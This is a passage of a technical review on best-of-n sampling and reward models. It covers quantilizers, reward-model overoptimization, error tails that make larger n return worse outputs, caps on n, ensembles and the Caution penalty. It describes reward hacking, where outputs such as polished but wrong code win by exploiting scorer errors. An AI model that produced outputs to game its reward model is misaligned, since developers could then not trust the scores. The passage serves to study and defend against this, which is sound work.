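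*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes a point that applies to every rule of this kind.

Selection can only return an output the language model wrote, so in the paper, the chance of finding a rare exploit depends on how often the model writes it and the number of outputs sampled.

Suppose one output in 1,000 is harmful and the reward model overrates it so badly that it always ranks first. A pool of sixteen contains at least one harmful output with probability 1 − 0.999^16, or 1.6 percent, and best-of-16 always returns one when the pool contains any. A random pick from the top four returns one in about a quarter of those cases, or 0.4 percent of the time overall.

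The table compares several rules. The quality figures come from the sixteen-output pool and leave out the rare harmful outputs.

| Rule | Most it can multiply expected harm | Chance of returning the harmful output | Average true quality above the pool's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary draw | 1 | 0.1% | 0 points |
| Random pick from the top 8 of 16 | 2 | 0.2% | 6.4 points |
| Top score of 4 | 4 | 0.4% | 8.6 points |
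| Random pick from the top 4 of 16 | 4 | 0.4% | 10.1 points |
| Random pick from the top 2 of 16 | 8 | 0.8% | 12.8 points |
| Top score of 16 | 16 | 1.6% | 14.8 points |

Best-of-n also limits how much harm can be multiplied, because it is the case where k is 1. A developer who wants harm multiplied by no more than four can generate four outputs and return the best. The lottery over sixteen has the same limit and improves quality slightly, by 1.5 points, but requires generating four times as many outputs.

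Whether the lottery beats best-of-16 depends on how bad a harmful output is. The lottery loses 4.7 points on every prompt to avoid a harmful answer on 1.2 percent of them, so it is better only if a harmful answer does more than about 400 points of damage, or 40 times the standard deviation of the scores. A leaked password or a deleted database could easily be that bad, unlike a clumsy paragraph. If one output in 100 is harmful, the threshold drops to about 43 points.

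The guarantee also helps when a developer knows the average size of the errors but not where they fall. With normal errors and an SEM of 4, scores overrate outputs by 1.6 points on average, counting the underrated ones as zero. If this overrating is treated as the harm, the guarantee limits it to an average of 4 × 1.6 = 6.4 points for a random pick among the top four outputs. Those four score 12.0 points above the mean on average, so the pick is on average at least 5.6 points better than the mean, even if the errors are concentrated on the top scorers. For best-of-16, the limit is 25.5 points and the winner scores 17.7 points above the mean on average, so in the worst case it is almost 8 points worse than an average output.

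### Lotteries in experiments

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, compared picking at random with taking the top scorer among outputs that a safety model had accepted. In a simulation, 2.5 percent of the accepted outputs were unsafe, and the reward model's errors were five times as large on those outputs. Taking the top scorer returned an unsafe output about 2 percent of the time with one candidate and more than 99.9 percent of the time with 8,192. Picking at random returned one near 2.5 percent of the time, however many candidates there were.

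The results with real language models were far less dramatic. Wachi and colleagues took 714 prompts from safety tests and generated 256 answers to each. With one reward model, the share of unsafe answers rose from 9.1 percent with one candidate to 13.4 percent with 256. With a second reward model and the same answers, it fell to 6.8 percent. The second model tended to rank unsafe answers lower, so picking the top scorer removed some of the unsafe answers that the filter had missed. A lottery over all the accepted answers would have lost that protection because it ignores the scores.

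Lotteries that give higher-scoring candidates better odds have also shown mixed results. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports only a modest benefit from such a lottery in tests with robot-control models.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) presents quantilizing as a defence against false reward signals for agents that learn by trial and error. A quantilizing agent may give up a lot of the reward it observes, but it can often end up with more true reward than an agent that pursues the highest signal.

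Carey tested the idea on three video games in which the score given to the system differed from the real aim. In pinball, for example, a player can trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. The quantilizers learned from the highest-scoring human play. In all three games they did better on the real aim than systems trained to maximise the score, but only one quantilizer, with q at 0.01 in a game about a hopping robot, clearly beat plain imitation of all the human play. In the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, including in pinball, the only game where the guarantee applied.

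A shortage of examples may explain part of this. Carey had 380 recorded pinball games, so the neural network had only 38 games in the top tenth to learn from. A system that draws from sixteen finished outputs avoids that source of error because it doesn't have to learn the top fraction.

### Where the limit is too weak

The limit is a multiple of the harm from an ordinary draw, so it is useless when ordinary draws are often harmful. With q at one quarter, a harmful share of 25 percent gives a limit of 100 percent. The 9.1 percent share in the experiment by Wachi and colleagues gives a limit of 36 percent, far above anything they observed. The problem particularly affects developers who have already trained the language model to score well on the same reward model, because the language model may then routinely write outputs that the reward model overrates.

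A low rate of harm can also be unacceptable for a large service. At a million prompts a day, a rate of 0.4 percent means 4,000 harmful answers. That is far fewer than the 16,000 from best-of-16, but a service that can't tolerate even one needs a way to recognise harmful outputs, which a lottery doesn't provide.

The proof requires that harm is never negative. Suppose some ordinary outputs do enormous unseen good and others do enormous unseen damage, and the two cancel out on average. A quantilizer could multiply the damage by four and lose all the good. Carey shows that only an ordinary draw keeps a guarantee in that case. If the unseen damage has a known limit and the unseen good has none, the best guarantee comes from either the top score or an ordinary draw, never from a quantilizer in between. For a throwaway script that the user will run once and check, the worst outcome is a few wasted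 minutes, so the developer may as well return the top-scoring version.

*When to use quantilization* explains that, even when all the hidden effects are harmful, a quantilizer beats ordinary sampling only if some fairly common options score well above the average. The sixteen-output pool meets that condition, because the top quarter averages 12 points above the mean. In a pool of nearly identical outputs, the lottery would add risk for almost no gain.

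MIRI lists repeated decisions as another weakness. When prompts are unrelated, each answer does its own damage, so the fourfold limit also holds for the total harm. But when an agent selects an action at every turn, the damage may come from a sequence of actions that are each harmless alone. If the agent picks from the top quarter at each of 20 turns, it can make one sequence 4^20 (about a trillion) times more likely. To keep the fourfold limit for the whole task, the developer would have to let the agent complete sixteen runs in a sandbox, score each run as a single output and draw one from the top four.

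## When more candidates make the choice worse: the tail of the error

Drawing more outputs can make best-of-n worse. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI found this in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They collected 8,500 grade-school maths problems and had a language model write 100 solutions to each training problem. They marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer, then trained a second model, the verifier, to estimate the chance that a solution was right. On new problems, the system returned the solution with the highest estimate.

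When a verifier chose among 100 solutions per problem, a language model with 6 billion parameters did slightly better than one with 175 billion that answered only once. Accuracy rose with the number of solutions up to about 400, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a longer search turns up more wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Taking a vote among the top-ranked solutions also did better than choosing the single top one. Voting worked best among the top three to five of 100 solutions, and among about the top 30 of 3,200.

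### A reward model in place of human judges

Measuring how the quality of ordinary chatbot answers changes over thousands of values of n would take far too many human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold model", and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They ran best-of-n with each small model and scored the winning answers with the gold model.

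As n grew, the winners' gold scores rose, peaked and fell. One curve fitted the results well:

gain in gold score = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

The quantity under the root is the KL divergence, which measures how far best-of-n shifts the returned outputs from ordinary draws. It grows slowly, from 1.8 at n = 16 to 5.9 at n = 1,000. α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it with a run up to 60,000.

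Quality peaks where d equals α/(2β), and the curve is fairly flat around that point. If the peak is at n = 64, the formula gives 94 percent of the peak gain for best-of-16, 87 percent for best-of-1,024 and 40 percent for best-of-60,000. The gain would not disappear until n reached about 890,000. If a reward model follows this curve, a developer who sets n too high wastes a lot of computing but loses little quality.

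Larger reward models gave higher peak gold scores. More training data also helped, although below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. When a larger language model wrote the answers, it gained less from selection than the smaller one did, but its gold score peaked at almost the same n.

Random error alone can't explain the decline. If errors are normally distributed and unrelated to quality, more outputs can only help, by the same argument as for strict ranking. Gao and colleagues therefore attributed the decline mostly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, a reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even when the extra length no longer helps. Their experiment can't detect errors in the gold model, so it probably understates how much a reward model's scores can differ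 from what people want.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts, to measure how much extra training data raises the peak. The best gain grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If that trend continued, going from 300,000 comparisons to 150 million would add only about three-quarters as much as going from 600 to 300,000 did. The same pattern held when noise changed a third of the labels. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and both fitted far better than a square root or a straight line.

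The problem occurs in robot control as well as in text. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that as the number of candidates grows, selection increasingly favours those whose predicted scores are too high.

### Average quality at each score quantile

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work with an exact formula for the average quality that best-of-n returns. They credit it to earlier work, including *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). Let u be an output's score quantile, so that an output at u = 0.98 scores higher than 98 percent of the outputs the language model would write to the same prompt. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of outputs at that quantile. Then:

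V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × n × u^(n−1) du

The weight n × u^(n−1) measures how likely the winner is to come from each quantile u. An output at quantile u wins only if the other n − 1 outputs all score lower, which has probability u^(n−1), and the factor n is there because any of the n outputs could win. As n grows, the weight moves to the top of the range. Half of all winners come from the top 4.2 percent of scores with 16 outputs, and from the top 1.1 percent with 64.

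Suppose quality rises steadily with the score, from 0.5 at the bottom toward 0.9 at the top, so Q(u) = 0.5 + 0.4u. In the top 2 percent of scores, however, it drops to 0.2, because the reward model badly overrates some poor outputs. The formula gives these averages:

| n | Chance that the winner is in the top 2 percent | Average quality | Average quality without the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.69 | 0.70 |
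| 4 | 8% | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.39 | 0.89 |

Best-of-4 is clearly better than an ordinary draw, best-of-16 is no better and best-of-64 is much worse. An evaluator who averaged over all outputs would hardly notice the defect, because it lowers the average only from 0.70 to 0.69.

In the same example, one more output changes the result only if it scores higher than the current winner. When a developer goes from 16 outputs to 17, there is a 1.4 percent chance that the new output moves the winner from the good range into the bad top 2 percent. This lowers average quality by about 0.010, while improvements within the good range raise it by about 0.001.

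Gui and colleagues prove that V(n) can fall only if Q falls somewhere, and that V never changes direction more often than Q does. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, a developer can stop at the first n where another output doesn't help, since no larger n will do better. Quality can also fall from the second output onward if the scores rank the outputs backwards. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* adds the possibility that quality falls at first and recovers later, in which case a developer who tried only small values of n would give up too early.

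The formula uses only the ranking of outputs, so compressing the scores into a range such as 0 to 100 doesn't prevent the decline as long as their order stays the same. A hard ceiling does change the result, because it creates ties for the top score, which are then broken at random.

A test with a small n can't rule out problems at a larger one, even if the curve is still rising where the test stops. If the defect affects only the top 0.1 percent of scores, 3 percent of winners come from that range at n = 32, but 63 percent do at n = 1,000.

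### What an extreme score is evidence of

Whether Q falls at the highest scores depends on how rare large errors are. Suppose half the outputs are right, with a true quality of 1, and half are wrong, with a true quality of 0. The reward model adds an error with a standard deviation of 1. An output that scores 8 is either right with an error of 7 or wrong with an error of 8. The odds that it is right depend on how much rarer an error of 8 is than an error of 7.

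With normal errors, an error of 8 is about 1,800 times rarer than an error of 7, so the output is almost certainly right. Laplace errors have a sharper peak and thicker tails, and each further point makes them rarer by the same factor, here about 4. With a heavy-tailed distribution, such as Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom, an error of 8 is only 1.7 times rarer than one of 7. The score then says little about whether the output is right:

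| Score | Chance the output is right: normal errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors (Student's t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 80% | 86% |
| 4 | 97% | 80% | 74% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 80% | 63% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 80% | 56% |

Gui and colleagues prove the general result for the case where quality has an upper limit and errors don't depend on quality. With normal errors, best-of-n keeps improving toward the best possible quality, but more and more slowly. With Laplace errors, it levels off above the average. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the quality of an ordinary draw. A small share of heavy-tailed errors mixed in with normal ones has the same effect, but at a larger n.

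Their simulations matched the theory. With quality spread evenly over a fixed range, normal errors never made the chosen candidate's quality decline up to n = 512. The heaviest-tailed errors always did, even when scores and quality correlated at 0.95. A more accurate scorer only delayed and reduced the decline. With the heaviest-tailed errors, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak in quality from n = 12 to n = 32 and cut the later loss from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of quality.

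Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, had already proved a similar contrast between light and heavy tails. They also checked two real reward models and found that the scores looked roughly normally distributed overall. An adversarial search against one of the models found texts with higher scores, but the language model's chance of writing the highest-scoring one was about 1 in e^1340, so no feasible number of draws would produce it.

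That is reassuring only if errors have nothing to do with quality, and Kwa and colleagues say this assumption probably fails in practice.

### Larger errors on worse outputs

Normal errors can also ruin best-of-n if they are larger for bad outputs. Suppose half the outputs are right and score 60 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The other half are wrong and score 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Given one right and one wrong output, this scorer prefers the right one 81 percent of the time, which most developers would accept. Best-of-n then gives these results:

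| n | Chance that the winner is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 73% |
| 16 | 67% |
| 64 | 50% |
| 256 | 27% |

The wrong outputs score lower on average but spread out more, so they account for most of the extreme scores. A right output has to be four standard deviations above its group's average to score 80, while a wrong one needs only three. An output that scores 80 is therefore wrong about 94 percent of the time. An output that scores about 73 is equally likely to be right or wrong, and above that, a higher score means the output is more likely to be wrong.

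Gui and colleagues prove that, with normal errors, the average quality at very large n approaches whichever level of quality has the largest errors. If that level is below average, best-of-n is worse than a random pick. In one of their simulations, quality fell by 0.60 standard deviations between n = 32 and n = 512, although the scorer ranked 83 percent of pairs correctly. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by treating best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. Even normally distributed scores can produce reward hacking if the scores of wrong answers vary enough.

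A real scorer could behave this way. Zhu's judge mostly erred by crediting checklist items that an answer lacked, so its errors vary more on weak answers. If the mistakes are independent, the error has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points for an answer with five of the ten items and 0.3 for one with nine. A ten-item checklist limits the damage because no answer can score above 10, but an open-ended reward has no ceiling. Larger errors on the unsafe outputs also explain why best-of-n did so badly in the simulation by Wachi and colleagues.

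### Mathematics held up and code did not

Gui and colleagues looked for declines in real data, starting with mathematics. A language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems from MATH-500 and 1,319 problems from GSM8K, the set Cobbe and colleagues created. Four reward models scored all the answers. The researchers counted a decline only when the drop from the best n to the largest n was too big to be due to chance.

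When the reward models saw the question along with the answer, none of the eight combinations of model and problem set showed such a decline. The researchers then removed the question and sent the answer alone, as if it were a user's message. With one reward model, Tulu-3 8B, accuracy on MATH-500 now peaked at n = 4 and fell 6.0 percentage points by n = 256. The change of format probably did much of the harm, because the decline largely disappeared when the researchers kept the usual format and replaced the question with a note saying that it had been left out. A small bug in the code that prepares text for the reward model could cause the same problem.

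For a broader test, Gui and colleagues used data from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024). The data include 32 answers to each prompt, written by one of four language models, on five kinds of task: general knowledge, mathematics, science, code and following instructions. A program had marked every answer right or wrong. For each of the 65 combinations of 13 reward models and five tasks, Gui and colleagues compared the four highest-scoring answers to each prompt with the average answer.

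In 59 combinations, the top four were better than average. All six exceptions were in code, on a set of short Python problems called MBPP+:

| Reward model | Pairs of right and wrong programs ranked correctly | Accuracy of the top four, compared with average | Best n, up to 32 | Loss at n = 32, compared with the best n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −1.4 points | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −2.8 points | 2 | 4.3 points |
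| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −3.9 points | 1 | 4.5 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −6.8 points | 1 | 7.6 points |
| Starling-7B | 39% | −15.7 points | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −11.4 points | 1 | 17.1 points |

Only Eurus-7B clearly showed the pattern that Cobbe and colleagues had seen, where more outputs help at first and then hurt. Four of the six models ranked fewer than half the pairs correctly, so they were worse than chance at recognising a working program. A developer could reject those four for that reason alone, without analysing the tail of their errors. The losses for Skywork-Llama-8B and InternLM2-1.8B are less certain than those for the other four models.

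Starling-7B lost 16.5 points on code, even though it is one of the two reward models whose scores had looked roughly normal to Kwa and colleagues. The shape of the score distribution alone can't show whether the highest-scoring outputs are good.

The wrong programs at the top of the rankings looked polished. Compared with other wrong programs, they were about 13 percent longer and more likely to be valid Python, to define the function the problem asked for and to include a description of it. They were less likely to include examples or tests. Reward models may have scored these programs highly because they looked professional, though these comparisons can't establish the cause. Length was a poor guide to correctness in the evaluation by Frick and colleagues, where a deliberately naive scorer based on length ranked the right program higher in only 31 percent of pairs.

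Reward models can do better than chance on code, and the best one in that evaluation picked the right program in 74 percent of pairs. Results also depended on which language model wrote the programs. Among programs by Llama-3-8B, the four that Eurus-7B rated highest were 13.0 points more accurate than average, but among those by Claude 3 Haiku, its top four were 12.7 points less accurate. A developer who changes the language model therefore has to test the reward model again, even if the task stays the same. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rate of six in 65 is weak evidence about current ones.

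### Choosing a cap on n

Gui and colleagues turned the comparison into a procedure for choosing n:

1. Split the prompts into two halves, with answers already marked right or wrong.
2. In the first half, check whether the four top-scoring answers are less accurate than average.
3. If they are, find the n that gives the best accuracy in that half and use it as a cap. Otherwise keep n at 32.
4. Measure the effect of the cap on the second half, then swap the halves and repeat.

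The second half matters because the best n in any sample is partly luck. Over all 65 combinations, the cap raised accuracy by 0.9 points on average, because it rarely changed anything. In the six bad cases, it raised accuracy by 9.2 points, about as much as a softened version of best-of-n did by favouring high scores without always taking the top one.

For Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B, almost all the benefit came from not selecting by score. With a cap of 1, the developer generates one output instead of 32 and returns it. This saves compute, but a developer who wants better code needs a different scorer.

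The researchers also asked which measurement best predicted where a cap would help. They compared measurements by AUC, the chance that a measurement gives a higher risk to a case where the cap helped than to one where it didn't. Checking the top four answers scored 0.983. Plain ranking accuracy, the share of right-wrong pairs that the reward model orders correctly, scored 0.972, and the difference could be due to chance. A measure of how far the top scores spread out, which needs no marked answers, scored 0.355, which is worse than guessing.

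The near-tie is useful to developers because pairwise accuracy is simple to measure. In theory, a scorer can rank most pairs correctly and still fail on the top-scoring answers, but in this data the scorers that failed there were mostly bad at ranking in general. This comparison rests on very few cases, since a cap clearly helped in only nine of the 130 half-samples. It makes sense to measure ranking accuracy on the actual task first, then check the top answers if the scorer passes and n will be large.

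Both checks need answers that have already been marked. For code, a test suite can mark thousands of programs with little effort, but a developer who has a good test suite can often run it on the candidates directly and rely less on the reward model. For advice or essays, where developers have the most use for a reward model, people have to do the marking.

The data leaves out the hardest prompts as well. Frick and colleagues generally dropped prompts where fewer than 10 percent of the answers were right, and these are the prompts where a developer is most tempted to keep drawing. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) explains the danger for a verifier that simply accepts or rejects each answer:

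share of accepted answers that are wrong = (1 − a) × e / p

Here a is the chance that the language model answers correctly, e is the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, and p is the share of all answers the verifier accepts. Suppose the verifier accepts every right answer and 1 percent of wrong ones. If the language model is right half the time, about 1 percent of the accepted answers are wrong. That share rises to about 50 percent if the model is right once in 100 attempts, and to about 91 percent if it is right once in 1,000.

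When human experts rechecked accepted answers for that paper, the share that were wrong rose with the number of attempts needed to get a first acceptance. LLM judges underestimated the problem. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* cites a similar earlier finding for code, where wrong programs that pass the unit tests limit what repeated attempts can achieve, and the best number of attempts is often small. An answer that passes on the second try is therefore more likely to be correct than one that passes after 500 failures.

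## Giving each output its own margin of error: ensembles and the Caution method

Reward models make larger errors on some outputs than on others. For example, a model trained mostly on short factual answers may be much less accurate on a long dialogue. A developer who can estimate the error in each score separately doesn't have to select the output with the highest score.

Researchers have estimated the error in each output's score from the disagreement among several reward models and, more recently, from how unusual the output is. Both approaches have improved best-of-n in experiments, but both can miss large errors. Researchers have not yet tested whether the estimates are accurate for the highest-scoring outputs.

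### Pulling each score toward the mean

Suppose true quality in a pool is normally distributed with mean M and variance V, and the error in output i's score Xᵢ is normal with a standard error of sᵢ. There are then two pieces of evidence about the output's true quality T, the pool's mean and the output's own score. The best estimate is the value of T that makes this sum as small as possible:

(T − M)² / V + (Xᵢ − T)² / sᵢ²

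Setting the derivative to zero and solving for T gives:

expected T = M + wᵢ × (Xᵢ − M), where wᵢ = V / (V + sᵢ²)

The weight wᵢ is the reliability of that one score. Equal errors leave the order unchanged, but if the errors differ, the formula pulls the less certain scores further toward the mean, and the order can change.

If true scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, a score of 2.0 with an error of 0.5 has a weight of 1/1.25, or 0.8, so the estimate is 1.6. A score of 2.3 with an error of 1.5 has a weight of only 1/3.25, or 0.31, so the estimate is 0.7, and the output with the lower score is selected.

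In the sixteen-output pool, the variance of true quality is 84, and the top output typically leads the runner-up by 4.9 points. If the runner-up has the usual SEM of 4, the top output loses first place only when its SEM is above 7.4. Small differences in SEM therefore rarely change the winner in a pool like this.

### Shrinking the score or subtracting the error

Most work on reward models uses a penalty instead:

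penalised score = Xᵢ − λ × sᵢ

With λ set to 1, the two scores in the example become 1.5 and 0.8, so the penalty picks the same winner as shrinkage. The two rules can disagree when scores are below the mean. For example, if one output scores −1.0 with an error of 0.5 and another scores −1.2 with an error of 1.5, shrinkage gives −0.8 and −0.4, which ranks the second higher. The penalty gives −1.5 and −2.7, which ranks the first higher. A low score with a large error is weak evidence that an output is bad, so shrinkage moves the estimate up toward the mean, whereas the penalty lowers it further.

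The table gives the average true quality of the winner when half the outputs have an error of 0.5 and half have an error of 1.5. The unit is one standard deviation of true quality.

| Rule | Two outputs | Sixteen outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Top score | 0.38 | 1.08 |
| Score minus the error | 0.34 | 1.27 |
| Score minus twice the error | 0.24 | 1.33 |
| Shrunken estimate | 0.42 | 1.35 |
| Perfect choice | 0.56 | 1.77 |

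With two outputs, the penalty does worse than ignoring the errors, because it favors the more certain output even though that output is no better on average. With sixteen outputs, the top raw score comes from the less accurately scored half 77 percent of the time, and subtracting twice the error does almost as well as shrinkage.

Shrinkage is the best rule for average quality only if the size of the error is unrelated to quality. If worse outputs have larger errors, as in some of the cases where adding candidates made the choice worse, a large error is evidence of low quality, and a penalty makes sense even for scores below the mean. A penalty is also easier to apply because it can use any number that rises with the error, while shrinkage needs each error in the same units as the score.

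### Conditional standard errors in testing

Psychologists have a similar refinement for bands. In 2005, Philip Bobko, Philip Roth and Alan Nicewander criticised bands based on one average error and examined the effect of conditional standard errors, which give the typical error at each score level. For a test of k questions on which a person gets x right, a standard formula by the psychometrician Frederic Lord is:

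conditional SEM = √(x × (k − x) / (k − 1))

On a 100-question exam, this gives an error of 5.0 points for a person with 50 right answers and 2.0 points for a person with 96. A 95 percent band is about 5.5 points wide when based on the error at 96 and 13.9 points wide when based on the error at 50.

On a test, a conditional standard error changes who is in the band but doesn't reorder the candidates. Everyone with 96 right answers gets the same margin, and a higher score still means a higher expected true score. But a reward model can give two outputs the same reward with very different errors, so a developer has to estimate the errors from something other than the reward.

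### Where the error in a rating comes from

When people or LLM judges give the scores, the developer can break the error down by source. Scherbaum and colleagues did this for structured interviews for 37 city jobs, in which two raters scored each candidate on 7 to 13 questions. The usual method averages each rater's marks and checks how well the two averages agree. For one job, this gave a reliability of 0.94 and an SED of 1.6 points. Counting the other sources of error lowered the reliability to 0.42 and raised the SED to 5.0 points. Across all the jobs, the SED from the usual method was generally 40 to 50 percent smaller than the SED that counted the other sources.

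Much of the difference came from candidates who did well on some questions and badly on others. This unevenness is measurement error if the questions are a sample of the many the employer could have asked, because another sample would have given another score. If the questions cover everything the job requires, the unevenness is a fact about the candidate. A developer must likewise decide whether an LLM judge's checklist is a sample of possible criteria or covers everything the output needs to do.

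Separating the sources of error also shows which additional ratings would reduce it most. Suppose that 30 units of error variance come from one judge's particular reaction to an output, and another 30 from randomness in a single reading. One reading then has an SEM of √60, or 7.7 points. Ten readings by the same judge reduce only the randomness, so the SEM falls to √33, or 5.7 points. One reading by each of three different judges lowers it to √20, or 4.5 points, with less than a third as many calls.

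This calculation leaves out mistakes that all the judges make. Scherbaum and colleagues give the example of two interviewers who both mark women down because they think a job is unsuitable for women. Their agreement raises the usual reliability estimate. Scherbaum and colleagues believe their method would reveal this bias, but that seems too optimistic, because if every interviewer marks women down by the same amount, the lower marks look like real differences between candidates.

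Zhu found the same difficulty with a single LLM judge. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have looked no more reliable. Random errors at the same rate would have lowered the coefficient to 0.470. The judge's actual errors barely lowered it because they clustered within answers and so looked partly like differences in quality.

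Other researchers have applied these methods to language models that grade writing. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) separates rater error from task error in an exam in Chinese scored by both humans and models. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) also examines halo, where one strong impression affects the marks on every criterion, and changes between versions of a model. A developer who relies on a judge's measured error should measure it again when the provider updates the model.

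### Five reward models instead of one

An ensemble is a set of reward models that score the same output. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles with the setup of Gao and colleagues, in which a large "gold" model stands in for human judges. They trained five small reward models on the same data, each with a different random seed, which sets the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

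The researchers then ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 outputs per prompt, ranking the outputs by the mean of the five rewards, the lowest of the five, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. At the largest n, the ensembles' gold scores were up to about 30 percent higher than the average for a single reward model. When the researchers mislabelled a quarter of the training pairs to imitate disagreement among annotators, the gain rose to about 75 percent. Part of the gain came from the ensembles mostly avoiding the decline in gold score that occurs with a single model at such a large n.

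When Coste and colleagues ranked outputs by the mean score, the gold score still fell at large n with the noisy labels, because one member that scores an output far too high can raise the average enough for that output to win. The gold score did not fall under the two cautious rules. Four members did noticeably better than three, and a fifth added little.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They trained five language models from scratch with different seeds, then made five reward models from each, giving 25 for every task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest reward models averaged 71.4 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models built on different language models scored the same sixteen outputs, the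 highest-scoring output differed more than half the time.

For the summaries, the researchers measured how often the winner of best-of-n beat an ordinary output:

| Scorer | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five reward models built on the same language model | 87.3% |
| Five reward models built on different language models | 90% |

The judge in these comparisons was a larger reward model trained on the same data, so it may have shared some of the ensembles' errors. A separate language model also preferred the ensembles' choices. Its preference for the more varied ensemble over the other was significant on summaries but not on chatbot answers.

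The penalty did little in this experiment. The plain mean was usually as good, or nearly as good, as any other rule, and subtracting the standard deviation helped slightly only with smaller models on the summaries. Most of the benefit therefore came from averaging away random error, and very little from giving each output its own margin of error. Coste and colleagues saw more need for caution, but they used noisier labels and about 200 times as many outputs.

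The members of an ensemble also need a common scale. The zero point of a reward is arbitrary, so one member might score every answer to a prompt 100 points lower than the others. The lowest of the five scores would then always come from that member, and the other four would have no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a training term that keeps the rewards of each pair of answers close to zero.

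### When every member makes the same mistake

Suppose five reward models each have the pool's SEM of 4 points, an error variance of 16, and half of this variance is common to all five. Averaging their scores leaves the common variance of 8 and reduces the rest to 8/5, so the SEM falls only to √9.6, or 3.1 points. But the five scores for an output have a standard deviation of 2.8 points. A developer who assumes independent errors would divide that by √5 and report an SEM of 1.3 points, less than half the true SEM.

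The error that the models share can be very large for unusual outputs. Suppose annotators slightly preferred longer answers, and five reward models learned to add 0.9, 0.95, 1.0, 1.05 and 1.1 points for every extra 100 words. For an answer with 1,000 unnecessary words, the undeserved bonus averages 10 points, with a standard deviation of 0.8 across the five models. Subtracting two standard deviations still leaves a bonus of 8.4 points.

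Eisenstein and colleagues found real errors like this after training language models to score well with an ensemble. About 8 percent of the chatbot answers in the preference data contained lists, but after training about half did. Reddit summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All the ensemble's members rewarded these changes, so disagreement among them did not reveal the errors.

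Ensembles estimate uncertainty fairly well for text near the boundary between good and bad answers in the training data. Far from that data, members trained on the same examples tend to extrapolate in the same direction. Building the members on different language models helps, but training several language models from scratch is expensive. The problem should be milder with best-of-n, which shifts the outputs much less than further training does.

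### How Caution measures unfamiliarity

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, give each output a penalty with only one reward model. Their method, Caution, lowers the scores of outputs that differ from what the language model usually writes. It has four steps:

1. The language model answers a set of prompts. Nobody has to grade the answers.
2. The reward model processes each answer, and the developer records the numbers that come out of one of its inner layers (the tenth, in the main experiments).
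3. The developer trains a second network, the predictor, to reproduce those numbers from the prompt and the answer.
4. For each new candidate, the system computes the squared distance between the predictor's numbers and the reward model's. It subtracts a multiple of this distance from the reward and returns the output with the highest result.

The predictor should be accurate on text like its training examples and inaccurate on other text. Researchers in reinforcement learning already use this kind of prediction error as a bonus, called curiosity, to encourage a system to explore unfamiliar situations. Caution uses the same error as a penalty instead. This takes only a few extra passes through modestly sized networks, and those passes can run in parallel with the scoring.

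The distance measures how unfamiliar an output is, not how wrong its score is. It also isn't in reward points, so Yu and colleagues rescale the distance and the score to the same spread. To use the distance for a band or for shrinkage, a developer would first have to collect marked answers and check how large the scoring errors are at each distance.

The choice of training examples for the predictor also matters. A reward model is least reliable on text unlike its own training data, but the predictor is trained on the language model's outputs, which the researchers treat as a practical substitute. If the reward model overrates a style that the language model uses often, the predictor will predict accurately on that style and Caution will not penalise it. Caution may also penalise a correct solution to a very hard problem because the solution is unusual.

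### What the theory proves

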